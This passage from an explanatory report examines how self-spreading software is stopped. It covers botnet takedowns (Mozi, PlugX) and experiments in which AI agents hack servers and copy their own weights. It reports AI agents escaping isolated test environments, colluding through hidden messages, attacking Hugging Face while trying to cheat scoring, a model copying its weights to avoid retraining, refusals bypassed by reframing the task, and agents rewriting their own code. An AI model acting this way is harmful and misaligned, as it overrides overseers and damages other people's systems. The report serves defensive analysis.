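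Devices infected with Mozi were still scanning the internet and infecting others in 2025, although many reports had described the update as the end of the botnet. Mohammed and colleagues monitored it for ten months that year and counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in a study from 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in one from 2019.

Their data start too late to show whether Mozi recovered from a deep fall or never fell as far as ESET's measurements suggested. ESET's figure of more than 200,000 bots in 2023 isn't comparable, because it counts every bot seen over a longer period. Such totals grow quickly in a botnet with high turnover. Mohammed and colleagues recorded some 350,000 identifiers while crawling the network for about four months. A device creates an identifier when it becomes infected.

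Half of the infections lasted less than 10.4 hours and the average infection lasted about two days, yet the botnet stayed roughly the same size. New infections must therefore have replaced lost ones at about the same rate, so b was close to c. An update that disables most of the infected devices at once lowers I, but the botnet can grow back if some infected devices and plenty of vulnerable ones remain.

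Nobody seems to be directing Mozi any longer. The researchers saw five versions of the program and five sets of instructions in circulation, and no new ones appeared during the study. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. Its two most common sets of instructions still tell devices to report to a web address that is offline. Anyone with the signing key could presumably still use the botnet.

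The network's longest-lived devices are something of a weak point. Mozi's devices keep any peer in their lists that continues to answer, so the devices that stay active longest end up in many lists. A group of 83 devices that stayed active throughout the crawl appeared in the lists of 71 percent of the others. Mohammed and colleagues suggest removing such devices or poisoning the peer lists, and expect this to neutralise the botnet. Either method would make Mozi harder to revive but probably wouldn't stop it spreading, because a device needs only a vulnerable target and its own stored copy of the malware to infect another one.

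### Buying PlugX's command address for $7

PlugX is a program for spying on and controlling other people's computers, and groups linked to China have used it since at least 2008. One version, compiled in July 2020, also copied itself to every USB drive plugged into an infected computer. Researchers attribute this version to a group known as Mustang Panda. The Justice Department says the Chinese government paid the group to develop it.

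The worm was built to take orders from a single internet address. When two researchers at the French security company Sekoia checked that address in September 2023, no machine was using it, and they obtained it from a hosting company for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that within half an hour their server was receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months they recorded 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The operators had lost or given up their only way to control the infected computers, but the worm was still spreading from drive to drive.

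PlugX used no signatures and didn't check who was answering, so whoever held the address could give the computers orders. The abandoned worm was therefore dangerous, because a criminal could also have bought the address. The same weakness gave the researchers two ways to remove the malware. The first was to trigger PlugX's built-in self-delete command. This took one short reply from the server, which was the same for every computer, but it left infected USB drives infected. The second was to send the computer a removal program, which could also clean a USB drive if one was plugged in at that moment. This was much more intrusive because it moved and deleted files on the owner's drive.

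Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to use either method, because removing software from other people's computers without permission could be illegal. It built a website where each country could select the networks it wanted to clean. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removal, and ten carried it out. The campaign mostly used the self-delete command.

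The Paris prosecutor's office opened the operation with Europol on 18 July 2024. By the end of the year, the server had sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 internet addresses, few for a worm of this size. In a late December report quoted by The Hacker News (2024), Sekoia explained that the participating countries weren't the most heavily infected and that some had selected only certain networks or addresses. Each address received almost eleven messages on average. Some addresses probably had several infected computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected from a drive.

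### Deleting malware under a search warrant

In the United States, the FBI asked a federal court in Philadelphia for permission under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), the rule of criminal procedure it had also used against Kelihos. FBI agent Newman (2021) had also used the rule in *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which requested a warrant for computers infected with the malware Emotet.

The Kelihos warrant had let the FBI redirect the bots but not remove anything from them. The PlugX warrants allowed the FBI to delete the malware, treating deletion as a way to seize evidence and a tool of the crime. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, filed for the ninth of these warrants in December 2024, describes the procedure. When an infected computer contacted the server, which French police now controlled, the server requested the computer's internet address. If the address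 was American, the server sent the self-delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect other files or send any of the owner's data.

The court issued the first of the 14-day warrants on 28 August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over fifteen months, so the FBI may have cleaned more than a tenth of the infected computers.

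The FBI didn't ask the owners first. It got permission to delay telling them until 11 January 2025, arguing that early publicity would let the hackers change the malware, and then notified them through their internet providers. The researchers who wrote a removal program for Storm in 2008 had worried about crashing computers and breaking the law. The FBI largely avoided both problems by getting a warrant and using a tested command built into the malware.

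The removal reached only computers that could contact the server. PlugX also remains on networks that have no internet connection, and on USB drives that may lie unused for years before someone plugs them in. Aimé and Meslay call its method of spreading "nearly unstoppable".

### What the cleanups relied on

| Malware | What would make it stop | Who could use this | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
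| Conficker | an update signed by its authors | only the authors | nearly a million machines after six years |
| WannaCry | an answer from one domain name | anyone who registered the name | altered versions, and copies that couldn't reach the name |
| Mozi | an update signed with its private key | whoever had the key | about 12,500 devices a day in 2025 |
| PlugX worm | an unsigned order to delete itself | whoever held one internet address | infected USB drives, and computers outside the operations |

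The quick results all came from a function the malware's authors had built into it. Defenders had no such function for Conficker and had to wait years while the number of infected machines fell. The same was true of Mozi until someone with the key intervened.

Malware authors include these functions so that operators can update their bots or withdraw from a computer without leaving traces, but the same commands work for anyone else who gains access to the channel. Software meant to run without an operator has less need of them. A self-directed agent might have no removal command and no address from which it accepts updates. Even if an order to stop reached it, the agent might decide not to follow it, whereas PlugX could not refuse.

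Four cases are a small sample, and defenders in these cases also had an advantage unrelated to obedience. The worms' code was fixed, or changed only when a person released a new version, so what researchers learned from one copy applied to all the others. The Honeynet Project analyzed Conficker and built a tool that removed it from running computers and a "vaccination" tool that protected healthy computers against three of its variants. Hutchins needed only one copy of WannaCry to find the domain name. An agent that worked out a different way into each machine, as the experimental worms driven by language models try to do, would force defenders to repeat much of this work.

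Patches also lower b for every worm that uses the flaw, including worms that nobody controls. But they protect only the machines that get them. In September 2025, the number of devices spreading Mozi at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, although the worm hadn't changed. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old or discontinued devices had come online there, still vulnerable to flaws that had been public for years.

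## Experiments with AI agents that copy themselves

A worm such as WannaCry is a small program that can run as soon as it reaches a vulnerable computer. But an AI agent that copies itself must set up the program around the model, a set of instructions, and either the model's weights or a connection to a machine that has them. The result counts as a replica only if the new agent can send requests to a model and act on the replies.

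Until 2026, researchers mostly tested the steps of self-replication separately. Using RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues found that the leading models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves but succeeded at many of the steps. According to AISI, the British government institute behind the tests, models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and keep their access. In May and June 2026, two groups reported experiments that combined breaking into machines with copying the agent onto them.

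### Breaking in and installing a model

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran more than 1,000 trials for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In the basic set-up, an agent ran on one machine, and a web application with one deliberate, fairly simple flaw ran on another. The researchers told the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model and its agent program there. They counted a trial as a success if the copied model answered requests on its new machine.

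The table shows five of the ten models tested. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | All runs | Refusals | Working replicas, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
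| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers, so the agents that used them couldn't access their weights and copied Qwen's instead. These agents' results indicate how well a stronger model can do the work, but they don't show that Claude or GPT could copy itself.

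Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it makes some models look more dangerous than they were in practice. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 produced a replica in 15 percent of runs and Qwen3.5-122B in only 7 percent. But someone who wanted to release such an agent could keep rewording the request, or retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

The smaller Qwen model apparently did better than the largest one, but the samples are too small to be sure. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 22 to 47 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 10 to 33 percent for Qwen3.5-122B. The two models also ran inside different agent programs, which may account for some of the difference.

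The Claude models rarely failed to break in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working replicas. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 replicas. All the improvement was in the later steps, which included moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting the copied model to run.

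Qwen3.5-122B had more trouble at both stages. It gained full control in 30 of 47 runs, but it started the second agent, which was meant to do the copying, in only half of those. Later failures usually happened because a transfer took too long or an agent used up its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. A better agent program could probably prevent some of these failures even with the same model.

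The targets were much easier to compromise than a well-run server. They had no firewall or monitoring software, and they stored login details where an intruder could read them. The agent also received the target's name in its instructions. Palisade expects the main obstacle outside a laboratory to be finding vulnerable servers with graphics processors powerful enough to run the model.

### Four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes

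Palisade also tested whether a replica could make another replica. The researchers saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, restarted it, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. It produced a working replica in 10 of 114 runs. They repeated this with one of the new replicas, which succeeded in 6 of 94 runs, again excluding refusals. Each round began from a copy that already worked, so these are success rates for single steps.

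In a separate demonstration, the researchers let a chain of replications run without restarting it. They launched Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. The agent broke into a server in the United States and installed its own weights, its program and the original prompt. That replica did the same to a server in Finland, and the replica there did the same to one in India. The three break-ins took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last replica was working and could have continued.

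The agents didn't have to search for their targets, because the researchers had set the same host name on each machine to point to the next server. They did this so that one prompt would work throughout the chain.

The demonstration is also a single run, so it says little about how often such a chain would succeed. If each step had the 33 percent success rate that this model achieved in the basic set-up, the chance of three successes in a row would be

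P = (1/3)³ ≈ 0.037

or about one in 27. A real population of agents would not have to succeed the first time, however, because an agent that failed could try again or choose another target.

### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested repeated attempts on a larger scale. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small devices, and planted at least one weakness in each machine. In each of 15 runs, they released their worm from a single machine and let it run for seven days without human help.

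The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. The worm started with no information about the network or its weaknesses. The program around the model divided each attack into stages. It also made the model abandon an approach after repeated failures, because the model otherwise tended to keep trying plans that couldn't work.

On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness in 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started replicas on 20.4. The 23.1 machines made up 70 percent of the 33 on the network. The paper gives this share as 73.8 percent, but that is the share of the machines whose weakness the worm had identified. Counting each step of copying from the first machine as a generation, the replicas reached an average of 5.1 generations, and seven in the longest chains.

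The spread was slow for a worm, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Defenders would therefore have had more time to respond than they had with WannaCry, which repeated one prepared attack. Faster hardware and more efficient models would shorten that time.

However, patching a single flaw would have done less to stop the worm. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the worm access to public information about these flaws, and it gained full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm with a fixed set of attacks would have needed a new version from its developers to exploit these flaws.

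Several times, the agents rewrote parts of their own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, although the researchers had not told them to improve themselves. Because an altered agent might report its results wrongly, the researchers independently confirmed that a replica was running on each machine. Since such a worm can change its own code, defenders might learn less about its other copies from a captured one than they did with Conficker, whose code changed only when its creators released a new version.

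### Why many unreliable copies did better than one

The individual agents succeeded in only 44 percent of their attempts to take control of a machine. In about two thirds of the failures, the agent had chosen a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a syntax error.

Mistakes of this kind matter less when there are many attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

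P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.44, this gives a 44 percent chance of success with one attempt, 69 percent with two and 94 percent with five. At that rate, the worm would have taken over about 31 of the 33 machines with five attempts on each.

The actual average was 23.1, so the attempts can't have been independent with equal chances of success. The worm quickly took over the easy machines and then kept failing on the much harder ones, which pulled down the overall success rate. Guan and colleagues also calculated a success rate for each machine. These rates averaged 52 percent for machines with known software flaws and 55 percent for those with more general weaknesses, such as poor configuration. All the copies also used the same model, so they probably shared many of its limitations. The formula therefore overstates what additional copies can achieve.

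Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's persistence to its many replicas. A new replica approached a difficult machine with a fresh line of reasoning, so it was less likely to get stuck on another agent's failed plan. Replicas could also attack different machines at the same time, and each reserved its target so that no two worked on the same one. Agents shared the passwords they found, which was important because some machines could be entered only with a password from elsewhere on the network.

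This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having many copies from the effect of making many attempts. The worm could copy itself in all 15 main runs, so they don't show how far a single agent would have got by clearing its memory after each failure and trying again. A single agent would at least have been slower, since it could attack only one machine at a time.

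### The chokepoint in the experiment

Once an agent had taken control of a machine, it copied itself there 88 percent of the time. The researchers had written tools that packaged the worm, installed its dependencies and launched the new replica, and the model stepped in when something went wrong. Without these tools, the agents kept making errors when they tried to install the software they needed, so the success rate would probably have been much lower.

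The main runs also didn't test whether the worm could run entirely on the computing power it captured. Guan and colleagues had only 30 graphics processors for 15 simultaneous runs, so the runs shared them in a pool. A replica on a captured machine sent its requests to the replica that had created it, which passed them on in the same way until they reached the first machine, the only one connected to the pool.

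The first machine was therefore a single point of failure, since switching it off would apparently have left every replica in that run without a model. Guan and colleagues write that their worm has no single point of failure, because its design lets agents redirect requests to other captured machines with graphics processors. That may be true of the design, but the main runs didn't test it.

In a separate test of part of the design, the researchers gave an agent full access to machines with graphics processors and asked it to set up both the model and a replica there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69 percent), compared with 94 percent when the new replica could use a model already running elsewhere. The worm could therefore have set up more machines to run its model, but the test didn't measure how well a network of replicas would have switched to them if the first machine had failed.

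The network was unusually easy to spread through. Every machine had a weakness and could be reached from every other, which is rare in a well-run company network. None had antivirus or other software to detect attacks. The worm did not conceal its activity, and it left consistent traces that monitoring software could have picked up. Detection would probably have slowed it considerably, though a worm designed to hide would leave fewer traces.

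Guan and colleagues expect surviving replicas to take back machines that defenders have cleaned, and Palisade argues that defenders would have to disable every copy. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither group tested them, because neither experiment included anyone trying to remove the agents.

### Smaller models on cheaper devices

The need for powerful graphics processors limits where such agents can run. Two researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, investigated whether cheaper devices would be enough (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

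Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the network as eight simulated Android devices that accepted remote control without a password. An agent running on GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout. The agent installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices, a far smaller model that couldn't have continued the spread. The agent therefore still depended on one server, much as Guan and colleagues' replicas depended on their first machine.

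The researchers also ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes at that speed, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to attack one machine.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's current level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think agents that can copy themselves between cheap devices could follow soon after, although the number of agents might take days to double. The forecast extrapolates from a test in which breaking in required almost no skill, so a model that passes it may still fail on real devices. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, said he would have predicted the summer of 2027.

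Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts they will do much that is new. Botnets already infect many kinds of device, he told Engadget, but people have to adapt the malware to each kind. AI could take over that work and change the economics of attack and defence. He thought Anthropic hadn't demonstrated this convincingly, and he objected to the term "self-replicating" because the researchers had split a model among several devices. This matters for takedowns because a model that needs 15 devices to run might stop working when one is switched off.

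Software can also copy itself without breaking into computers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents EternalSeedBox, a system that pays for new servers with Bitcoin and installs itself on them, so its funds limit how fast it can grow. Guan and colleagues' worm, by contrast, is designed to use captured machines, so each new infection would cost its operator nothing.

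*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic review of the evidence, covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025, so it does not include these experiments. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The newer experiments tested more of the replication process and would probably improve the rating. However, their targets were still easy and undefended, so they do less to address the reviewers' concern that results from artificial settings may not carry over to the real world.

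### Ability and inclination

All the agents in the Palisade and Guan experiments spread because researchers had set them to do so. The replication rates therefore measure only capability, meaning whether an AI system can replicate if it tries. Palisade distinguishes this from propensity, which is whether the system tries without being told.

An agent that someone releases on purpose may need only an initial instruction to keep spreading. In Palisade's four-machine chain, the researchers gave one instruction at the start, and each agent passed it to the next along with the weights. The agents needed no further orders and no goal of spreading that they had formed themselves.

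A model might refuse such an instruction, but refusals in Palisade's trials were inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 percent of runs against the first target, none of the 114 against the second and 78 percent against the third. Describing the task as a security competition or a safety test could get past a refusal. These refusals might inconvenience an operator who relied on one model, but they would be a poor defence for anyone else.

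An agent's inclination to copy itself matters more when it might do so without instructions. Palisade cites several experiments in which models did something like this under particular conditions. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure in their work. In another, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

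Those results show that a situation can prompt a model to copy itself, but they don't show a lasting drive to do so. Palisade's researchers argue that such a drive could develop in future systems as companies train models to pursue goals over longer periods, since an agent that gets shut down can't finish its task. According to Palisade, models' success rate at self-replication in AISI's tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts.

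## What self-directed agents still need from others

An AI agent that has copied itself to new machines may have no operator or command server, but it still needs a model and hardware that can run it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once an agent has left its original machine and begun to replicate, there is "no single off switch". One way to test this claim is to ask who could withhold each thing the agent needs.

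| What the agent needs | Who could withhold it | How quickly | What the agent could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| access to a company's model | the company | at once, if it knows which account to close | stolen account keys, or an open-weight model |
| a machine that can run an open-weight model | the machine's owner or hosting company | at once, if someone finds the agent there | another captured or rented machine |
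| the model's weights | sites that offer them for download | at once, for new downloads only | a copy from another replica |
| money to rent servers | whoever pays the agent | when its savings run out | captured machines |

### Agents that depend on a company's account

An agent that relies on a company's model stops working when the company closes the account. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that relied on its model. According to Guan and colleagues, the attackers bypassed the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operations. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign. Most of the attackers' work therefore depended on a service that Anthropic could refuse to provide.

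Attackers can make this harder by using other people's accounts. A program identifies itself to a model provider with a key, a long code that works like a password, and anyone who steals the key can send requests at the owner's expense. Guan and colleagues kept their worm from using keys to show that it could spread without them, but they expect that a future worm could collect keys from the machines it captures. The provider would then have to tell the worm's requests apart from the customer's. It could cancel a stolen key in seconds, but a worm with more keys would switch to another.

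Closing an account also does not stop an agent that has already installed a replacement model. In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, which would still have worked if Anthropic had then closed the account behind Claude.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped all of them, but it didn't connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

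OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, so some of them may have been impossible. The agents worked in isolated environments with no direct access to the internet.

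Two researchers at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the best outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand complete records of agents' work. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their text. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face.

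The agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to, but they did so in pursuit of a goal that OpenAI had given them. Many had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions.

The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset, and eventually ran their own code on 41 of the company's production machines. There, one agent installed a small control program that fetched new commands every five seconds from another public dataset. The captured machines were much like the bots in an ordinary botnet, because they had no model and received their commands from agents that were all at OpenAI.

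| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI investigates an alert and traces it to agents in the test, but lets the run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package server, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | the tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
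| 19 July | an alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the agents to the attack and stops the tests |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using this family of research models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

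OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop the agents. In June, on-call staff knew that agents were exchanging messages through the package server, but advised that the run didn't need to end. In July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed a password the agents had shared, and restarted the tests. Within two days of the rebuild, the agents had found another way out. Unlike a bot, which can't invent a new channel once its fallback has closed, these agents still had a capable model and used it to look for one.

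Hugging Face had no comparable means of stopping the agents at their source. It caught and contained the intrusion, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI could have switched the agents off, but for a week after the break-in it didn't know they were responsible.

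The attack had ended by then for other reasons. Hugging Face's response presumably played a part, but Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July, mainly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers had identified. The agents had also learned little that would help them cheat. A self-directed agent with no limit on its running time would not have been stopped by the end of a run.

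After OpenAI identified the agents, it needed several days to shut everything down. The shutdown also didn't remove things the agents had left behind that others could use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stored signing key on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task. Responses will probably become faster, but outsiders can't easily judge the claim about monitoring, because OpenAI developed the monitoring further after learning what to look for.

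*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial models' safeguards also hindered the investigation because they couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 events. This independence from providers helped the investigators, but it would also make a self-directed agent hard to stop.

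### Machines with graphics processors

An agent with an open-weight model has no account that a company could close, but few machines can run a capable model at a useful speed. Guan and colleagues built a network in which 5 of the 33 machines were designated as having graphics processors. Replicas of their worm on the other 28 are designed to send their requests to a captured machine that can run the model. Defenders could therefore concentrate on those five.

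If defenders removed all five at once, the remaining replicas would still be running but could no longer choose a next step, unless a machine elsewhere was answering their requests. Guan and colleagues assume that a worm entering a new network can at first use processors it captured earlier, outside that network, so defenders would have to block traffic to those machines too.

Removing four of the five would slow the worm, because a single machine would have to answer every replica's requests and each attack requires hundreds of them. But the worm could use the remaining machine to win back the others. In Guan and colleagues' tests, breaking in worked in 44 percent of attempts, and agents with full access to such a machine set up both the model and a new replica in 68.8 percent. If both rates applied, a single attempt on a cleaned machine would succeed with probability

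p = 0.44 × 0.688 ≈ 0.30

With one independent attempt on each of the four machines, the chance of recovering at least one would be

P = 1 − (1 − 0.30)^4 ≈ 0.76

The true figure would be lower if defenders repaired the weaknesses before putting the machines back into service, and higher if the worm kept trying. In either case, it would be much safer to remove all five at nearly the same time, as defenders did with Gameover ZeuS's channels, though nobody has tried this against the worm.

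Outside a laboratory, defenders wouldn't have a list of five machines. Guan and colleagues used two kinds of processor from product classes that have sold in the millions over the past four years and are common in cloud services, research centres and companies. Palisade points out that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors. An agent might therefore find few targets from the internet but many more once inside the right network.

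Owners have a financial reason to watch these machines closely. According to Palisade, a machine with a single A100, the processor that ran the smaller Qwen models, rents for $1 to $2 an hour. An agent that keeps that processor busy is using something its owner probably pays for and may want back.

### Moving 54 gigabytes

A replica that runs its own model also needs a copy of the weights. Their size is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes that store each one. For a model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each, this is

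27 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 54 × 10⁹ bytes = 54 GB

That fits in the 80 GB of memory on the A100 in Palisade's experiment, with room left for the text the model is working on. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter would reduce them to 13.5 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The larger Qwen model had 122 billion parameters but took up about 119 GB, so it must already have been compressed to about one byte per parameter.

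A file of S gigabytes takes 8S/r seconds to send at r gigabits per second. A 54 GB model file therefore takes about seven minutes at one gigabit per second, and 72 minutes at a tenth of that speed. Bots can receive an updated peer list or a new command in a tiny fraction of that time, so an agent that carries its own model gives defenders much more traffic to notice.

Palisade lists several signs that could reveal an agent copying itself: a large data transfer, unusual activity on the graphics processors, a newly started program for running models, and scans of the network. But the agents in its experiment used several transfer methods and set up each replica differently, so defenders couldn't search for one fixed pattern. Large transfers are also routine where people work with AI models, so the machines best able to run a replica are often the ones where its arrival stands out least.

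Defenders also have little time to respond. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Palisade cites. Even the much slower worm built by Guan and colleagues reached half of its network in about five days. But the ten-day figure covers all kinds of intrusions, many of which involve far less traffic than copying a model. A company that specifically monitored its graphics processors could probably respond sooner.

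In some of Palisade's successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there to the new machine, instead of sending the weights from its own. The researchers hadn't suggested this. Hugging Face could in principle refuse such a download or remove the model, but the agents still had a copy on their original machine, and each completed replica had its own. Removing a model would mainly affect agents that had lost their weights or were looking for a newer model.

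Companies have far more control over weights they haven't published. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the weights of its research models into restricted storage, deleted the original copies and began changing the encryption keys. To keep running one of these models elsewhere, an agent would have to steal the weights and get access to hardware powerful enough to run them.

### Servers that rent their successors

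An agent could also rent its hardware, but it would then need a hosting company and money. EternalSeedBox, the system described in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, automates renting without using an AI model. Each of its servers shares freely licensed videos and holds its own bitcoin. Every twelve hours, each server applies fixed rules to decide whether to extend its lease, pay for a new server or do nothing. If a server's lease is about to run out and it can't afford to renew, it sends its remaining money to the richest server in the group.

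The researchers tested the system in a simulation on one computer, using a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of the marketplace that rents out the servers. They gave the first server €10,000 and no further income. The group grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. Copying spread the money over more servers but couldn't create any. At the simulated rent of €3.27 a day, €10,000 always buys about the same total amount of server time:

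10,000 / 3.27 ≈ 3,060 server-days

In a second run, the servers received income, and between 40 and 80 of them were active for most of 510 days. This tested whether the replication rules worked, not whether the servers could earn enough to cover their rent. The researchers set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of the payments. The number of servers also depended on the researchers' settings, because they suspended the income at 60 servers and resumed it at 40. They did not settle how to persuade real users to pay.

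An AI agent would need much more money. At $1 to $2 an hour, a machine with one A100 costs $24 to $48 a day, so $10,000 would pay for roughly 210 to 420 days on a single machine, or 6 to 13 days on 33 machines. Several agents could share one machine to save money, but they would all depend on it.

EternalSeedBox has no operator after its first server, but others still have several ways to stop it:

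- It rents every server through a single marketplace, SporeStack, and has no second provider to turn to. If SporeStack refused its payments, existing servers would run until their leases expired and no new ones would appear. If the hosting companies behind the marketplace switched the servers off, the effect would be immediate.
- Every server checks one public code repository each minute and installs whatever new version it finds, without verifying a signature. Anyone who controlled the repository could shut down the whole group within minutes. This is the same kind of weakness that let researchers send PlugX a command to delete itself.
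- A server that can't find any others sends its remaining money to a wallet belonging to the person who started the system. Seizing this wallet would capture some of the money but wouldn't stop the other servers.

The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses, and most of them can be fixed. They plan to replace the update system with one in which users vote on changes, and say they will remove the shared wallet. Adding a second marketplace would require no code changes if it worked like the first. The need for income would be harder to remove, but cutting it off would take effect slowly. The run without income lasted five months on the first server's starting funds.

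### The dispute over remaining points of control

Guan and colleagues conclude that controls at AI companies, however good, would be "structurally irrelevant" to stopping their worm. This holds for refusing requests and closing accounts, because the worm never uses a company's model. They also argue that defenders have no single point to take offline, because no one vendor controls the model, the hardware and the surrounding program. Palisade reaches a similar conclusion about agents that have spread across many machines.

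The opposing view is that computing power, hosting and payment remain points of control even when the model is public. Its best support comes from limitations that the same papers describe. Palisade expects agents to struggle to find suitable machines, Guan and colleagues' weaker machines can't do anything without the stronger ones, and EternalSeedBox stops growing when it runs out of money or loses its only marketplace. These limitations matter because having the weights isn't enough to run a model.

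Much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes points of control from chokepoints. A chokepoint would disable most of a network on its own. The owner of a captured machine controls only that machine, and a hosting company controls only its own customers, but together they may still determine whether the number of replicas grows. In the equation for worms used earlier, dI/dt = (b − c)I, b is the rate at which each replica produces new ones, and c is the rate at which replicas disappear. A shortage of suitable machines lowers b, and owners who find and remove replicas raise c. If c is greater than b, the population shrinks even if no one finds a chokepoint.

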